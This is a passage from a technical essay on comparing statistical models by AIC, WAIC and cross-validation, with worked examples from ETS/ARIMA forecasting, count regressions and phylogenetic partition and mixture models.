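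*ARIMA vs ETS*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's online textbook on OTexts, explains when AICc can be used to choose between forecasting models. AICc is AIC with an extra penalty of 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), and Burnham and Anderson (2002) recommend it unless the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. According to the textbook, AICc can choose among exponential smoothing (ETS) models or among ARIMA models, but not between the two families, because they are different classes and software computes their likelihoods in different ways. A footnote adds that even two ARIMA models are comparable only if they use the same differencing, so the rule depends less on the model family than on how the software computes the likelihood.

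### One forecasting model with two scores

ETS(A,N,N) and ARIMA(0,1,1) are the same forecasting model written in two ways. In ETS(A,N,N), each observation is the previous level plus an unpredictable error, yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + εₜ, and the level then moves by αεₜ. Subtracting each observation from the next gives

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = εₜ + (α − 1)εₜ₋₁,

which is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model whose coefficient on the past error is θ = α − 1. With the same α, the two versions make the same forecasts. But their AIC values differ, as Hyndman points out on his blog in Hyndsight's *Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, because the likelihoods treat the start of the series differently. The ETS version estimates a starting level, ℓ₀, and scores all n observations. The ARIMA version scores only the n − 1 changes, and it averages over the unknown first error instead of estimating anything.

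With normal errors of standard deviation σ, and the same α and σ in both versions, the AIC of the ETS version is higher by almost exactly

ln(2πσ²) + ln(1 − θ²) + 2.

The first term comes from the extra observation, the second from averaging over the first error, and the 2 is the penalty for estimating ℓ₀. If α = 0.5 and σ = 1, the ARIMA version scores better by 3.6 points. But σ depends on the unit of measurement. In units a tenth of the size, σ is 10 and the gap grows to 8.2. In units ten times larger, σ is 0.1 and the ETS version scores better by 1.1. The forecasts are the same in every case, so these differences are not evidence that either version forecasts better.

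AIC values also differ between programs because some leave out constants. For a regression with normal errors, the complete AIC is n ln(MSE) + 2k + n + n ln 2π, where MSE is the mean squared error. The last two terms are the same for every regression on the same n observations, so some programs drop them. *AIC calculations* (2023), another of Hyndman's posts, fits one regression to 100 simulated points with two R functions. One gives an AIC of 275.6 and the other −8.2.

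### The cement example

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos fitted both families to 80 quarters of cement production, from 1988 to 2007. The software selected ETS(M,N,M), which has multiplicative errors and a multiplicative seasonal pattern, and a seasonal ARIMA model that takes differences from the same quarter a year earlier. Each model has seven parameters. They fit the training data about equally well, with root mean squared errors of 0.1022 for ETS and 0.1001 for ARIMA. But the reported AICc is −0.64 for ETS and −107.3 for ARIMA. By Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, a model more than 10 points behind has essentially no support, so the gap of nearly 107, taken at face value, rules out ETS.

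Most of the gap is a missing constant. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, give the quantity that the ETS function uses in place of −2 times the log-likelihood:

n ln(Σ εₜ²) + 2 Σ ln |rₜ|.

Here rₜ is 1 for additive errors and the model's prediction for time t for multiplicative errors. They note that the formula leaves out constant terms. A full normal likelihood would add n ln(2π/n) + n, which is −123.5 for 80 observations. Adding this to the reported scores puts ETS ahead.

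| | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Observations in the likelihood | 80 | 76 |
| Training RMSE | 0.1022 | 0.1001 |
| AICc as reported | −0.64 | −107.3 |
| AICc with the constant restored | −124.2 | −107.3 |
| BIC as reported | 14.48 | −92.63 |
| BIC with the constant restored | −109.1 | −92.63 |
| Test RMSE | 0.1839 | 0.1996 |

The corrected scores still don't cover the same data. ARIMA loses the first four quarters to differencing, which is why the penalties in its reported AICc and BIC match a sample of 76. The extra quarters help ETS here because a typical quarter has a probability density above 1 in these units, which lowers the AICc. If production were measured in units a thousand times smaller, each observation would add 13.8 points to a model's score. The four extra quarters would then add 55 points to ETS's score relative to ARIMA's, putting ARIMA ahead by 38. A rough correction that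 removes this dependence on units is to subtract four times ETS's average score per quarter from its total, which leaves ETS about 10 points ahead.

A second example in Hyndman and Khandakar's article has the same problem. For 55 years of American electricity generation, Hyndman and Khandakar report an AIC of 634.0 for ETS and 578.7 for ARIMA, and warn that the two are not comparable. Restoring the constant lowers the ETS value to 569.7, so ARIMA's apparent 55-point lead becomes a 9-point lead for ETS. The ETS likelihood again includes one more observation than the ARIMA likelihood.

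### What the forecast errors can settle

For the cement data, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos avoided these problems by forecasting the 25 quarters after 2007 from each fitted model. ETS had a lower RMSE than ARIMA, 0.1839 against 0.1996, and lower average absolute and percentage errors. For a shorter series, air passengers in Australia from 1990, they used time-series cross-validation, which forecasts each observation using only earlier ones. The mean squared error was 7.864 for ETS and 9.622 for ARIMA. Their code chose a new model from each family each time a data point was added, so this result compares two automatic procedures more than two fixed models.

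Unlike comparisons of the reported AICc values, these comparisons are fair because both families forecast the same observations in the same units. But each uses a single series. The cement forecasts all start from the end of 2007, so if a model misjudged the level of production at that point, many of its 25 errors would reflect that mistake. ETS's 8% advantage could easily be due to chance, and neither example gives a standard error for the difference.

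Neither family is better overall in larger tests. Hyndman and Khandakar describe results from the M3 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 3,003 series. ETS models did better on the seasonal series, and ARIMA models did better on the annual ones. Hyndman has speculated that ARIMA's larger choice of models harms its forecasts by adding uncertainty about which model to use.

Squared error also measures only the accuracy of the point forecast, not of the probabilities around it. An ETS model with additive errors and one with multiplicative errors make identical point forecasts if their parameters are the same, but their prediction intervals differ. Hyndman and Khandakar point out that squared error can't be used to choose between them, whereas AIC can, because it is based on the likelihood. Held-out log-likelihood can also be used for this. Computing it for one-step forecasts from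 ETS and ARIMA models would compare their full probability distributions for the same observations, and how each family handles the start of the series would matter much less.

Within a single family, AIC can work better than held-out testing. Snyder and Ord (2009), in *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, report that it does slightly better on average for choosing among exponential smoothing methods. Hyndman and Khandakar explain that there are often too few held-out errors for a reliable choice. AIC uses the whole series, and the omitted constants cancel when the models belong to one family.

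### Putting both families in one framework

Better software can remove much of the mismatch. Svetunkov (2026), in *Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model*, describes the program ADAM, which puts ETS, ARIMA and regression into a common form. His post on the blog Open Forecasting, *The first draft of “Forecasting and Analytics with ADAM”* (2022), argues that this makes the models' information criteria directly comparable. On a monthly series of airline passengers, ADAM scored both families on the same 132 observations. The best ETS model had an AICc of 971.5 and the best ARIMA model had 982.6.

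The ARIMA model nevertheless forecast the next 12 months better, with an RMSE of 19.1 against 26.2. This is weak evidence against AICc, because the 12 errors were far from independent. ARIMA's average error was −13.0 and its average absolute error 14.0, so nearly all of its forecasts missed in the same direction. The test also used squared error up to a year ahead, whereas AICc estimates the log score of forecasts one month ahead.

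The assumed error distribution affected AICc more than the choice of family did. Changing the ARIMA model's errors from normal to log-normal lowered its AICc from 1,020.2 to 982.6, a drop more than three times the final gap between ARIMA and ETS. If an analyst tries several distributions for one family and only the normal for the other, the comparison may reflect that uneven treatment instead of how the two families handle trends and seasons.

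Comparing the two families by AIC also requires counting their parameters in the same way. ADAM counts 17 for the ETS model, of which 13 describe the starting level, trend and seasonal pattern. Snyder and Ord call it a puzzle whether such starting values belong in the AIC penalty, and examine arguments on both sides. Leaving them out would lower this model's AIC by 26 points. ADAM's count of 16 for the ARIMA model also appears to include 13 starting values, since the model has only two coefficients and a scale. Leaving out the starting values would therefore have little effect on this comparison unless an analyst did so for only one family, which would decide the result.

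### Whether AIC needs nested models

Some statisticians object to comparing AIC across families even when the likelihoods are complete. Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other, as a fair coin is of a coin with unknown bias. The ETS and ARIMA families overlap but are not nested. Every linear ETS model has an ARIMA equivalent, but non-linear ETS models have none, and many ARIMA models have no ETS equivalent.

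The statistician Brian Ripley, replying on a mailing list for R users to someone comparing two regressions with different error distributions, called this an inappropriate use of AIC because Akaike had proposed it only for nested models (Ripley, 2003, *logLik.lm()*). Another user quoted a 1977 paper by Stone, which reported Akaike's remark that the restriction was unnecessary, but the user couldn't find the remark in Akaike's 1973 paper. Ripley answered that the burden of proof lies with those who say a method works. He added that AIC differences between non-nested models have large sampling fluctuations, and that one of the two regressions had not been fitted by maximum likelihood, which AIC requires.

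The historical argument over whether AIC requires nested models is inconclusive. In a 2004 chapter, quoted by Ben Bolker on a question-and-answer site for statisticians, Ripley lists nesting among AIC's crucial assumptions and cites a page of Akaike's paper. Bolker found that the page discusses the derivation for nested models, but he couldn't see how it supported Ripley's point. In *Nested AIC*, Roa (2006) argues from the same paper that Akaike's principle of choosing the model with the highest expected log-likelihood allows comparisons even between different kinds of probability distribution, as long as the analyst keeps all the constants in the log-likelihoods.

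The mathematics supports Roa's reading. AIC estimates each model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process, apart from an unknown constant that depends only on the truth. The constant cancels when an analyst subtracts one model's AIC from another's. Both models must describe the same data, but neither has to contain the other. According to Burnham and Anderson, the candidates don't have to include a true model either. They start from a more general criterion by Takeuchi, whose penalty depends on derivatives of the log-likelihood, and show that AIC's parameter count k approximates that penalty well if the model is close to the truth.

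The approximation behind AIC's penalty is poor for a bad model. Burnham and Anderson reply that a bad model will fit so much worse that its penalty hardly matters. This argument holds when the other model is much better, but not when both models are wrong in different ways and fit about equally well. Wood (2012), in *te( ) interactions and AIC model selection with GAM*, says that comparisons are somewhat more reliable for nested models because some of the approximation errors cancel, but he still considers AIC acceptable for models that are not nested.

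Ripley's point about sampling fluctuations is harder to dismiss. The difference between two models' log-likelihoods is a sum of n differences, one for each observation. If the smaller of two nested models is correct, the larger model's estimates approach it as data accumulate, so the individual differences shrink and the standard deviation of their sum stays roughly constant. With one extra parameter, the standard deviation of the AIC difference is about 1.4 however large the sample. Non-nested models can remain different however much data there is. If their log-likelihoods for a typical observation differ with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the AIC difference has a standard deviation of about 4 points for 100 independent observations and 40 points for 10,000.

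For this reason, Lumley (2012), in *The constant part of the log-likelihood in StructTS*, says AIC behaves correctly on average for non-nested models but may not lead to the best choice for prediction, even with unlimited data. He thinks AIC is probably safe for nearly nested models, such as special cases of one larger model that doesn't have too many more parameters. Burnham and Anderson also say their thresholds may need to be larger for non-nested models. A 10-point lead in AIC could therefore be decisive for one pair of models but well within chance for another.

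Held-out prediction has the same problem, because it also sums differences between the same two models. With either method, the analyst can estimate the noise from the individual differences, as in the coin example, though in a time series the estimate must allow for dependence between neighbouring observations. The comparison is still legitimate, but the sampling noise is a reason to report a standard error with it.

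In Hyndsight, Hyndman takes a similar position to Burnham and Anderson. He says that AIC can compare very different models if their likelihoods refer to the same data. He rejects using it to compare ETS with ARIMA because the usual software does not meet that condition, not because the families differ.

### When a comparison across families is valid

Most of the obstacles to this comparison are bookkeeping. The analyst needs to fit both models by maximum likelihood, keep every constant in the likelihoods, score the same observations in the same units, and count parameters by the same rule. If one model describes the logarithm of the series, the analyst also needs to convert its density back to the original scale. Lumley (2006) adds in *Nested AIC* that the likelihoods must be of the same kind, so the probability of a count can't be compared with the density of a continuous measurement. BIC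 has the same requirements and also needs the same n in both penalties.

An ARIMA model with differencing describes only how the series changes, not where it starts, so Hyndman and Khandakar say that the likelihood of the full series is "not actually defined". One remedy is to give the unknown starting values a normal distribution with a very large variance. But the data don't determine that variance, and if the score includes the first observation, multiplying the variance by 100 lowers the log-likelihood by 2.3 nats. Hyndman and Khandakar also found that choosing the amount of differencing by AIC in this way tends to produce too much differencing, so they use statistical tests for that step instead. BIC has the same problem, because the marginal likelihood it approximates also depends on the prior for the starting values.

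The objection that validation is circular has some merit here, though nowhere else in the comparison of ETS and ARIMA. The amount of differencing is part of the ARIMA model and determines which data the likelihood covers, so the choice of model partly determines the data used to test it. The analyst can prevent this by setting aside the same opening stretch of the series for both families and scoring their forecasts only on later observations.

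## Count data under different outcome distributions

The ETS and ARIMA scores weren't comparable because the software scored different observations and left out different constants. Count models can avoid both problems and still differ in their outcome distribution, which is the distribution a model gives an observation given its predictors. Vehtari's published case studies compare several such models. Vehtari also checks some of the scores by refitting the models without part of the data, which tests the complaint that WAIC takes its penalty from the model's own posterior.

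### Poisson and negative binomial models of roaches

The first data set comes from a pest-control experiment in 262 apartments. Vehtari (2017), in *Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison*, predicts the number of cockroaches trapped in each apartment from the number trapped before the experiment, whether the apartment received the treatment, and whether the building was restricted to elderly residents. The models also allow for how long the traps were out.

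The simplest of these models is a Poisson regression. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so if the predicted mean is 25 roaches, the model gives more than 95% probability to counts between 15 and 35. The real counts vary far more. The traps caught nothing in more than a third of the apartments and more than 100 roaches in some others. The negative binomial distribution has an extra parameter, φ, which raises the variance from μ to μ + μ²/φ, where μ is the mean. A zero-inflated version adds a separate model for excess zeros.

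| Model | Parameters | Effective parameters | LOO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 4 | 273.8 | −5,477.7 |
| Negative binomial | 5 | 8.5 | −882.0 |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 9 | 10.2 | −859.1 |

The effective number of parameters here is the in-sample fit minus the LOO score. It measures how much harder it is to predict an apartment the model has not seen.

The negative binomial model scores 4,595.7 nats higher than the Poisson model, with a standard error of 680. No error in the penalty could reverse this ranking, because even without a penalty the Poisson model would score −5,203.9 and the negative binomial −873.5, a difference of 4,330 nats.

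The Poisson model also understates the uncertainty in its estimates. In its posterior, the effects of all three predictors are clearly different from zero. Under the negative binomial model, the treatment effect is much closer to zero, and the effect of living in a building for elderly residents could be positive or negative.

### How the Poisson posterior misjudges its penalty

A penalty based on the number of parameters is far too small for the Poisson model. AIC would subtract 4 nats from the in-sample fit, but the gap between that fit and the LOO score is 273.8 nats.

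WAIC's penalty can be much larger, because it depends on how badly the model fits each point. Write η for the logarithm of the expected count μ. The Poisson log-likelihood of a count y is yη − e^η − ln y!, and its slope in η is y − μ. The posterior variance of one point's log-likelihood is therefore about

(yᵢ − μᵢ)² × var(ηᵢ).

The second factor, var(ηᵢ), is computed from the posterior under the Poisson assumption, so it is the right size only if the squared errors average μ. In that case the terms add up to about the number of parameters, but if the squared errors are much larger, the penalty grows in proportion. The Poisson model has 273.8 effective parameters and only 4 real ones, so the squared errors are probably roughly 70 times as large as the model assumes. WAIC can therefore partly reveal that a model is wrong, even though it is computed from that model's posterior.

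WAIC's approximation breaks down when removing a single observation would change the estimate greatly. Suppose 20 apartments share one Poisson rate, λ, and traps caught one roach in each of 19 apartments and 81 in the last. With a flat prior on ln λ, the posterior mean of λ is 5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. Without the last apartment, the mean would be 1, eight standard deviations lower. WAIC estimates the effect of removing that apartment using the full posterior, which gives almost no probability to rates near 1.

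For the apartment with 81 roaches, the in-sample log score is −130.4. WAIC subtracts a variance of 58.1, giving −188.5. Refitting the model without that apartment gives −199.0, so WAIC overestimates the score by 10.5 nats. The variance is far above the warning level of 0.4 that Vehtari and colleagues suggest. In the real data, the gap between the in-sample and LOO log scores averages more than 1 nat per apartment, so WAIC's penalty for the Poisson model can't be trusted there either.

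Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS), the usual shortcut for LOO, has the same difficulty, but the problem is easier to detect. To approximate the posterior without observation i, PSIS weights each posterior draw by 1/p(yᵢ | θ), so the draws that make yᵢ least probable get the largest weights. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest fifth of the weights and uses it to smooth them. The estimated shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail is. Above 0.5 the raw weights have infinite variance, and above 1 their mean is infinite too.

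In the example with 20 apartments, k for the last apartment is exactly 0.81, above the usual limit of 0.7. As λ approaches zero, the weight for that apartment grows like λ⁻⁸¹, while the posterior probability of a rate below λ shrinks like λ¹⁰⁰. The chance of a weight above w therefore falls like w^(−100/81), which gives k = 81/100. For this simple model, k is the apartment's share of all the roaches.

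Vehtari's *Roaches cross-validation case study* (2017), an earlier run of the analysis, reports 15 apartments with k̂ above 0.7 for the real Poisson model. The documentation of Stan, the modelling software used in these analyses, describes a similar Poisson fit with 17 such apartments, nine of them with k̂ above 1. That fit had 292.1 effective parameters, about 70 times the model's actual number of parameters.

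Vehtari recommends reading k̂ together with the effective number of parameters. If k̂ is high and the effective number exceeds the actual number of parameters, the model is probably badly misspecified. If the effective number is below the actual number but the model has many parameters for the amount of data, the model may be too flexible for the shortcut to work. In that case, k̂ can be high even if the model is true.

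Vehtari corrected the Poisson calculation by shifting and rescaling the posterior draws to better match the posterior without each problem apartment. This brought every k̂ below 0.7 and increased the negative binomial model's lead from 4,573.6 to 4,595.7 nats. The uncorrected calculation had overestimated the Poisson model's predictive performance by only about 22 nats.

Refitting also supports ranking the negative binomial model above the Poisson model. In another example from Stan, a Poisson model scored −1,741.0 on 52 apartments left out of the fit, or −33.5 per apartment. The LOO shortcut gave the negative binomial model a score of −882.0, or −3.4 per apartment. When Vehtari refitted that model ten times, leaving out a tenth of the apartments each time, it scored almost the same, −882.4.

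A model with good diagnostics may still not be the best available. The negative binomial model passed most of Vehtari's checks, but its predicted probabilities of catching no roaches were slightly off. The zero-inflated version scored 22.9 nats higher, with a standard error of 6.9.

### A false lead of 309 nats

WAIC's most serious error in the roach data involves a different Poisson model that fits well. Vehtari gave each apartment its own intercept, zᵢ, which raises or lowers its expected count. The intercepts come from a normal distribution whose width the model estimates. This model is close to the negative binomial model, which is also a mixture of Poisson distributions but uses a gamma distribution for the differences between apartments. The two models should therefore predict about equally well. The table gives the lead of the varying-intercept model over the negative binomial model.

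| Method | Lead in nats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| WAIC | 309.5 | 18.3 |
| PSIS-LOO, ignoring its warnings | 274.8 | 18.5 |
| Refitting in ten parts | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| LOO with each apartment's intercept integrated out | 3.6 | 7.6 |

Refitting the models removes almost all of the lead estimated by WAIC. In Vehtari's earlier run, the negative binomial model was ahead by 0.8, so the data don't show which of the two models predicts better. The lead under WAIC was 17 times its standard error, but the standard error measures chance variation between apartments, not error in the method.

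The lead comes from WAIC overestimating how well the model predicts individual apartments. Suppose the traps caught 100 roaches in an apartment where the typical count is 5, and the logarithm of the rate varies between apartments with a standard deviation of 2. When the model is fitted to data that include this count, the apartment's intercept shifts to match it, so the expected count is close to 100. The in-sample log score is then −3.57, and subtracting the variance of the log-likelihood, 0.50, gives a WAIC score of −4.07. If the count is held out, the prediction depends only on how rates vary across apartments, and the log score for exactly 100 roaches is about −7.34. WAIC therefore overestimates the score for this apartment by more than 3 nats.

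Vehtari and colleagues found the same pattern in the coaching data from eight schools. They multiplied the observed effects by increasing factors until the model barely pooled the schools. WAIC's penalty approached half a nat per parameter, while the true gap between fit and prediction could exceed the number of parameters. In such cases the variances rise only slightly above the warning level of 0.4, even though the error is large.

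The PSIS warnings were easier to notice. Before any adjustment, 202 of the 262 apartments had k̂ above 0.7. Shifting and rescaling the draws still left about 50 above that threshold. In the printed comparison from the earlier run, only the PSIS result includes a warning, which covers 51 apartments.

Refitting isn't the only solution. Vehtari also averaged each apartment's likelihood over the distribution of possible intercepts before applying PSIS:

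p(yᵢ | θ) = ∫ Poisson(yᵢ | e^(μᵢ + z)) N(z; 0, σ²) dz.

Here μᵢ is the part of the log rate that the predictors explain, and θ is the regression coefficients and σ. An apartment's own count no longer determines its intercept, so leaving that count out changes little. The score was −878.4, the effective number of parameters fell from 165.1 to 4.8, and every k̂ was below 0.7. WAIC would probably also work much better with this likelihood, since the apartment-specific intercepts caused the problem.

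The criticism that WAIC favours the model being scored is therefore partly right. WAIC approximates leave-one-out prediction, and the approximation is poor when removing an observation would change the posterior a lot. That can happen when the family is badly wrong, as with the plain Poisson model, or when the model has about one parameter per observation. In both cases the error makes the model appear to predict better than it does. Vehtari notes that WAIC tends to be slightly more accurate than PSIS-LOO when the effective number of parameters is small compared with the number of observations, although both errors are then very small.

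### Comparing probabilities with densities

Held-out scores avoid WAIC's approximation, but comparing them can still mislead if they are based on different quantities. For example, a Poisson model gives each count a probability, while a normal model gives it a density, which is a probability per unit of measurement and can be greater than 1.

*Nabiximols treatment efficiency* (Vehtari, 2024) uses data from a clinical trial of nabiximols, a cannabis-based medicine, as a treatment for cannabis dependence. At the start and after 4, 8 and 12 weeks, the researchers asked 128 participants how many days they had used cannabis in the previous 28. Llew Mills, one of the researchers, had fitted a normal model and a binomial model to the answers and asked whether LOO could be used to compare them.

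To make the comparison valid, the analyst turns the normal model into a model of whole days. The probability of 12 days is the area under the normal model's predictive density, p, between 11.5 and 12.5:

P(12 days) = ∫ p(u) du from 11.5 to 12.5 ≈ p(12) × 1.

The interval is one day wide, so the probability is almost equal to the density at 12. The LOO scores Mills had already calculated were therefore comparable, but only because the outcome was a whole number of days.

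Vehtari then refitted the normal model after dividing the outcome by its standard deviation, a common step before fitting a regression. The LOO score rose by 914.2 nats, although the model was essentially the same. One day was now only 0.093 units wide, so all the densities were higher. Multiplying each density by 0.093 corrects for this, lowering each log score by about 2.4 nats and the total by 914.3. The remaining difference arose because Vehtari did not rescale the priors.

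With the outcome in days, the normal model beat the binomial by 309.8 nats, with a standard error of 118.9. The normal model still predicted some values below 0 and above 28, and for one observation that Vehtari examined, its probabilities for the 29 possible answers added up to only 0.953. Giving probability to impossible answers rightly lowers its score. The binomial model did worse because its predictions were too narrow. Many participants had used cannabis on all 28 days or on none, and the model gave both answers too little probability.

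A beta-binomial model, which allows more variation than a binomial, beat the normal model by 538.8 nats and the binomial by 848.6. Without the correction, the rescaled normal model would have appeared to beat the beta-binomial by about 375 nats.

Some k̂ values in these comparisons were too high, including 64 for the binomial model. Vehtari corrected the calculation only for the beta-binomial model, which changed its lead over the normal model from 538.2 to 538.8. This was enough because scores with high k̂ values are usually too high, so accurate scores for the lower-scoring models would probably have been even lower.

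The models must also predict the same set of answers. Vehtari's next version used the answer from week 0 as a predictor instead of an outcome. Before comparing it with the earlier beta-binomial model, Vehtari removed the week 0 scores from the earlier model's total, because including them would have penalized that model for predictions the new version didn't make. The new version then scored 35.7 nats higher, with a standard error of 10.0.

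### Transformed outcomes

Taking the logarithm of an outcome also changes its scale, by a different amount at each value. *LOO-CV on transformed data* demonstrates this by writing one model for 30 simulated points in two ways, first with a lognormal distribution for y and then with a normal distribution for ln y. The two versions describe the data identically, but their LOO scores were −102.50 and −46.57, respectively.

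The correction follows from the rule for changing variables. With z = ln y,

p(y) = p(z) |dz/dy| = p(z)/y, so ln p(y) = ln p(z) − ln y.

The factor |dz/dy| is the Jacobian of the transformation. Subtracting ln y for each of the 30 points lowers the second score to −102.30. The remaining difference of 0.20 is small enough to come from the random posterior draws.

The same post fits straight lines to 46 values of breast cancer incidence in Finland, using the original values, their square roots and their logarithms. Before the correction, the scores were −194.26, 2.21 and 70.56. Afterwards they were −194.26, −115.17 and −100.44. The order stayed the same, but the logarithmic model's lead over the square-root model shrank from 68 nats to 15. Part of the remaining lead may come from the priors, because all three regressions used a prior standard deviation of 20 for the intercept and slope, although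 a coefficient of a given size means something different on each scale.

Analysts sometimes compare a Poisson model of counts with a normal model of log counts. Zero has no logarithm, so for data like the roach counts they would have to use something like ln(y + 1). An interval one roach wide, centred on the count, then has a width of about 1.1 on the transformed scale at a count of 0, but only about 0.01 at a count of 100. The analyst has to find the normal model's probability over each of these intervals before comparing it with the Poisson model. Relabelling the counts in a discrete model needs no correction, as long as each count has its own label, because the probabilities stay the same.

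### Textbook advice against comparing likelihoods

Richard McElreath's *Statistical Rethinking* (2016) advises readers to "only compare models that all use the same type of likelihood". His reasoning, quoted in the Stan forum discussion *Comparing different likelihoods with loo-cv*, is that information criteria depend on the deviance (−2 times the log-likelihood), which includes a normalising constant. The constants cancel between two models with the same outcome distribution but not between models with different ones, so according to McElreath the difference in WAIC can be misleading.

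In another discussion, *Information criteria*, a reader asked how this advice fit with the roach example, and whether that comparison was allowed only because the Poisson distribution is a special case of the negative binomial. Vehtari called the advice an "unfortunate mistake" and said that McElreath now knows better. As with ETS and ARIMA, neither model has to be a special case of the other.

The score should include the normalising constants because they make each model's probabilities add up to 1, so a model can't score higher on one outcome without scoring lower on others. For example, the Poisson log-likelihood includes the term −ln y!, which doesn't affect the estimates but equals −620 nats for an apartment with 153 roaches. Dropping it from the Poisson model but not from the negative binomial would raise the Poisson score by 620 nats for that apartment alone. McElreath's warning is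 correct for software that drops such terms, and Vehtari accepts in his reply in that discussion that some definitions of deviance discard information needed for the comparison.

In the forum thread *Can WAIC/LOOIC be used to compare models with different likelihoods?*, a user named Ladislas asked about the same advice, and Vehtari replied with the rules for densities and transformed outcomes. Both rules require every score to refer to the same outcome on the same scale. This requirement applies equally to AIC, BIC, WAIC and held-out scores.

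Vehtari also objects to the word "likelihood" in the advice, because the likelihood is a function of the parameters, whereas the comparison depends on the distribution of the data. Suppose events happen at random at a rate λ. One researcher watches for 10 hours and counts 5 events. Another waits for the fifth event, which comes after 10 hours. Both likelihoods are proportional to λ⁵e^(−10λ) as functions of λ. But the first researcher's model gives a probability for a count and the second's gives a density for a waiting time, so their log scores are not comparable.

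## Partition models against mixture models in evolutionary trees

Biologists infer the family tree of a group of species by comparing their DNA or protein sequences. They arrange the sequences in an alignment, a grid with a row for each species and a column for each site, in which all the letters in a column descend from the same position in a common ancestor. A model of evolution gives each column a probability. It consists of a tree, a length for every edge of the tree, and the rates at which one letter replaces another. The length of an edge is the expected number of substitutions per site along it. In the Jukes–Cantor model, the simplest for DNA, all substitutions are equally likely, and a site has the same letter at both ends of an edge of length d with probability

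1/4 + (3/4)e^(−4d/3).

The probability that a letter is the same at both ends of an edge is 0.95 for an edge of length 0.05 and 0.53 for an edge of length 0.75. Nobody knows the letters of extinct ancestors, so the software adds up the probabilities for every possible combination of them. It then searches for the tree and edge lengths that make the whole alignment most probable.

One set of rates and edge lengths rarely suits every site. Some positions in a protein hardly change, because most changes would stop the protein working, and some genes evolve faster than others. In a partition model, the analyst assigns each site to a block, usually by gene or by its place in a codon (the three DNA letters that encode one amino acid). Each block has its own rates and often its own edge lengths. A mixture model also has several classes of site, but the analyst doesn't assign sites to them. *IQ-TREE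 3* (Wong, Ly-Trong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model calculates the probability of each site as a weighted average over the classes. The two kinds of model can lead to different trees, so biologists need a way to choose between them.

### Conditional and marginal likelihoods

Both models give probabilities for the same columns, with no difference in units or missing constants. Their log-likelihoods still differ in kind:

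partition model: Σᵢ ln p(sᵢ | θ_c(i))

mixture model: Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ p(sᵢ | θₖ)

Here sᵢ is the column at site i, θₖ is the set of rates and edge lengths for class k, c(i) is the class to which the analyst assigned site i, and wₖ is the weight of class k.

Suppose there are two equally likely classes, and a site has probability 0.04 under its own class and 0.01 under the other. The partition model scores ln 0.04 = −3.22. The mixture model averages the two probabilities to 0.025 and scores −3.69. Over 1,000 such sites the partition model leads by 470 nats, although both models describe the two classes identically. The whole lead comes from assigning sites to classes, which AIC does not penalize because the labels don't count as parameters.

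The partition model's likelihood is conditional on the labels, whereas the mixture model's is marginal, meaning that it averages over the possible classes. (The marginal likelihood behind BIC averages over parameter values instead.)

Putting sites in the wrong block reduces the partition model's lead. Each misplaced site scores ln 0.01 = −4.61, which is 0.92 nats below the mixture. If the rates and edge lengths stay fixed, the average lead per site is 0.470 − 1.386ε, where ε is the share of misplaced sites. The partition model stays ahead until about 34% of sites are misplaced. With 25% misplaced, it leads by 123 nats per 1,000 sites.

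This lead may be fair. Biologists usually know which gene a site belongs to before they compare the species, so the gene label can serve as a predictor, like the treatment in the roach experiment. Statisticians routinely compare regressions with and without a predictor. If the partition model scores better, it predicts sites better for someone who knows the labels. But it doesn't necessarily describe evolution more accurately, and biologists want an accurate tree.

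### Simulations with sites in the wrong block

Crotty and Holland (2022), in *Comparing Partitioned Models to Mixture Models*, tested whether the model with the better AIC also gives the better tree. They simulated 100 alignments of 10,000 sites on a tree with two pairs of species. In one class of sites, one species in each pair had a branch of length 0.75 and the other had a branch of length 0.05. In the other class, these lengths were reversed. Such trees are prone to long-branch attraction, in which fast-changing lineages share letters by chance and an overly simple model treats them as close relatives.

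Crotty and Holland fitted GHOST, a mixture model whose classes have separate edge lengths, and partition models with increasing proportions of sites in the wrong block. GHOST found the correct tree for all 100 alignments, as did the partition model with every site in the correct block. With 5% of the sites in the wrong block, the partition model found the correct tree 97 times. With 10% or more it never did, although a random guess among the three possible trees for four species would be right a third of the time. Yet the partition model had a better average AIC than GHOST with up to 30% of the sites in the wrong block, so between 10% and 30%, an analyst relying on AIC would have preferred a model that always found the wrong tree.

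Crotty and Holland's second experiment used 20 alignments of 12 species, with random edge lengths and more general substitution rates. Every model found the correct tree, so they compared the estimated edge lengths with the true ones. GHOST was more accurate once more than about 2% of the sites were in the wrong block, but the partition model had the better AIC until about 24% of the sites were in the wrong block.

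Real blocks probably do contain sites of different kinds, because parts of the same gene can evolve under different constraints, and PartitionFinder, a widely used program for choosing partitions, merges blocks but doesn't split genes. Crotty and Holland describe a GHOST analysis of a sodium channel gene in 11 fish species that detected a signal from the evolution of electric organs. A partition by codon position missed this signal because the relevant sites were spread over all three positions. Information criteria would still have strongly favoured the partition model.

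Crotty and Holland conclude that researchers should not use information criteria to choose between partition and mixture models. They recommend fitting both and investigating any disagreement. They also question whether prediction is the right goal, because an analysis of a gene already includes all its sites and "we do not expect to ever observe new sites".

AIC might have been estimating predictive accuracy badly. To test this, Liu, Charleston and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Akaike Information Criterion and Bayesian Information Criterion*, compared AIC with the quantity it is meant to estimate, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process, which they could calculate because they had simulated the data. Each alignment had eight species and two blocks of 1,000 sites. They swapped from 0% to 50% of the sites in steps of 5%, with 100 alignments at each step.

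When every edge was long enough for more than five expected substitutions per block, AIC was accurate enough to rank the models correctly by their true divergence. Both AIC and the true divergence favoured the partition model when up to 25% of the sites were swapped, and usually favoured the mixture model at 30% or more. But the mixture model estimated the edge lengths better at 15% or more. Error in AIC therefore can't explain why it favours partition models, because the divergence it estimates favours them too.

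BIC switched at the same point as AIC. Liu and colleagues used a version for partition models from Susko and Roger (2020), in *On the Use of Information Criteria for Model Selection in Phylogenetics*:

BIC = −2 ln L + Σₖ qₖ ln nₖ + q_c ln n,

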